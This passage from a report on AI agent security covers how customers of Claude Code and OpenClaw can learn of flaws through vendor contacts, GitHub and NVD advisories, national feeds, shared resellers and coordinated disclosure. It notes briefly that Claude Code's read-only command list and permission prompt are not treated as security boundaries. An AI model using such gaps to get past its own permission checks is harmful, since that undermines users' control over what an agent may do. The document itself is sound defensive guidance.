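The question about security boundaries could have helped users of Claude Code. If they had known that Anthropic did not consider its list of read-only commands a security boundary, they could have added their own limit on files.

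Before a routine meeting, the customer should read the release notes and public advisories, then ask only about what they leave out. It also helps to retest the agent first, so the team can bring the results. In AG-014, the retest comes four days before the vendor contact on 12 January. The customer should record the answers in the register with a date, and make a new estimate if an answer changes an assumption.

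Customers should not rely on meetings alone for urgent news from a vendor. They need an address that several people read, because the one person who knows the vendor may be on holiday when an attack occurs.

### Customers without a private contact

A company with ten subscriptions probably cannot negotiate a notice clause or a monthly call, but it can still follow public feeds. OSV's *GHSA-3x3x-h76w-hp98* (2026) shows that GitHub reviewed one OpenClaw advisory on 3 March, 16 days before the flaw appeared in the NVD. For that flaw, following GitHub's advisories instead of the NVD could have saved about as much time as the average wait for a monthly call.

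Governments also publish free vulnerability feeds. The Dutch national cyber security centre, for example, provides machine-readable data, although the terms in NCSC-NL's *CVE-2026-28454* do not guarantee that the data are complete. Feeds cannot include unpublished fixes, so they only partly replace a vendor contact.

Small customers could share a contact, such as a reseller, managed security provider or industry group, who would send the vendor one list of questions and pass the answers on to everyone. The vendor would have fewer messages to handle, and the customers would have more influence together than any one of them has alone. They would need rules about confidential answers, but most questions about defaults and model versions should not require secrecy.

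Volunteer projects have a different problem, which is finding time to read reports. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, writes that GitHub showed 1,309 security advisories for the project between 10 January and 30 April, or about 12 a day. The maintainers, most of whom have day jobs, published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. They made those decisions under their own scope rules, but they had to read the reports either way. If one in a thousand owners of the 500,000 exposed installations sent a question each month, the project would get about 17 more messages a day.

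Owners should therefore rely on OpenClaw's advisories and release notes, and ask general questions in public so one answer reaches everyone. A company that needs guaranteed replies could pay a support provider or give the project some of its engineers' time. OpenClaw's *Security Policy* asks people to help by sending fixes. Vincent Koc, an OpenClaw maintainer, told GitHub that the project has built relationships with the maintainers of software it depends on.

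This kind of help can lead to better access. Tencent provides OpenClaw with full-time maintainers, and its internal security team has a direct "vulnerability-sync line" to the project. Steinberger does not say whether Tencent learns about flaws before other users. If it does, it could protect many people early, but owners without such a line would stay exposed longer, and each extra recipient makes a leak more likely.

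As a fair compromise, vendors could give private notice only of details that could help attackers before a fix exists, and publish those details when the fix is ready. They can publish changed defaults, new model versions and most known limits from the start. Anthropic already did this for Claude Code's permission prompt in its bug bounty rules, and could put the same notice in the product's release notes, where customers are more likely to see it.
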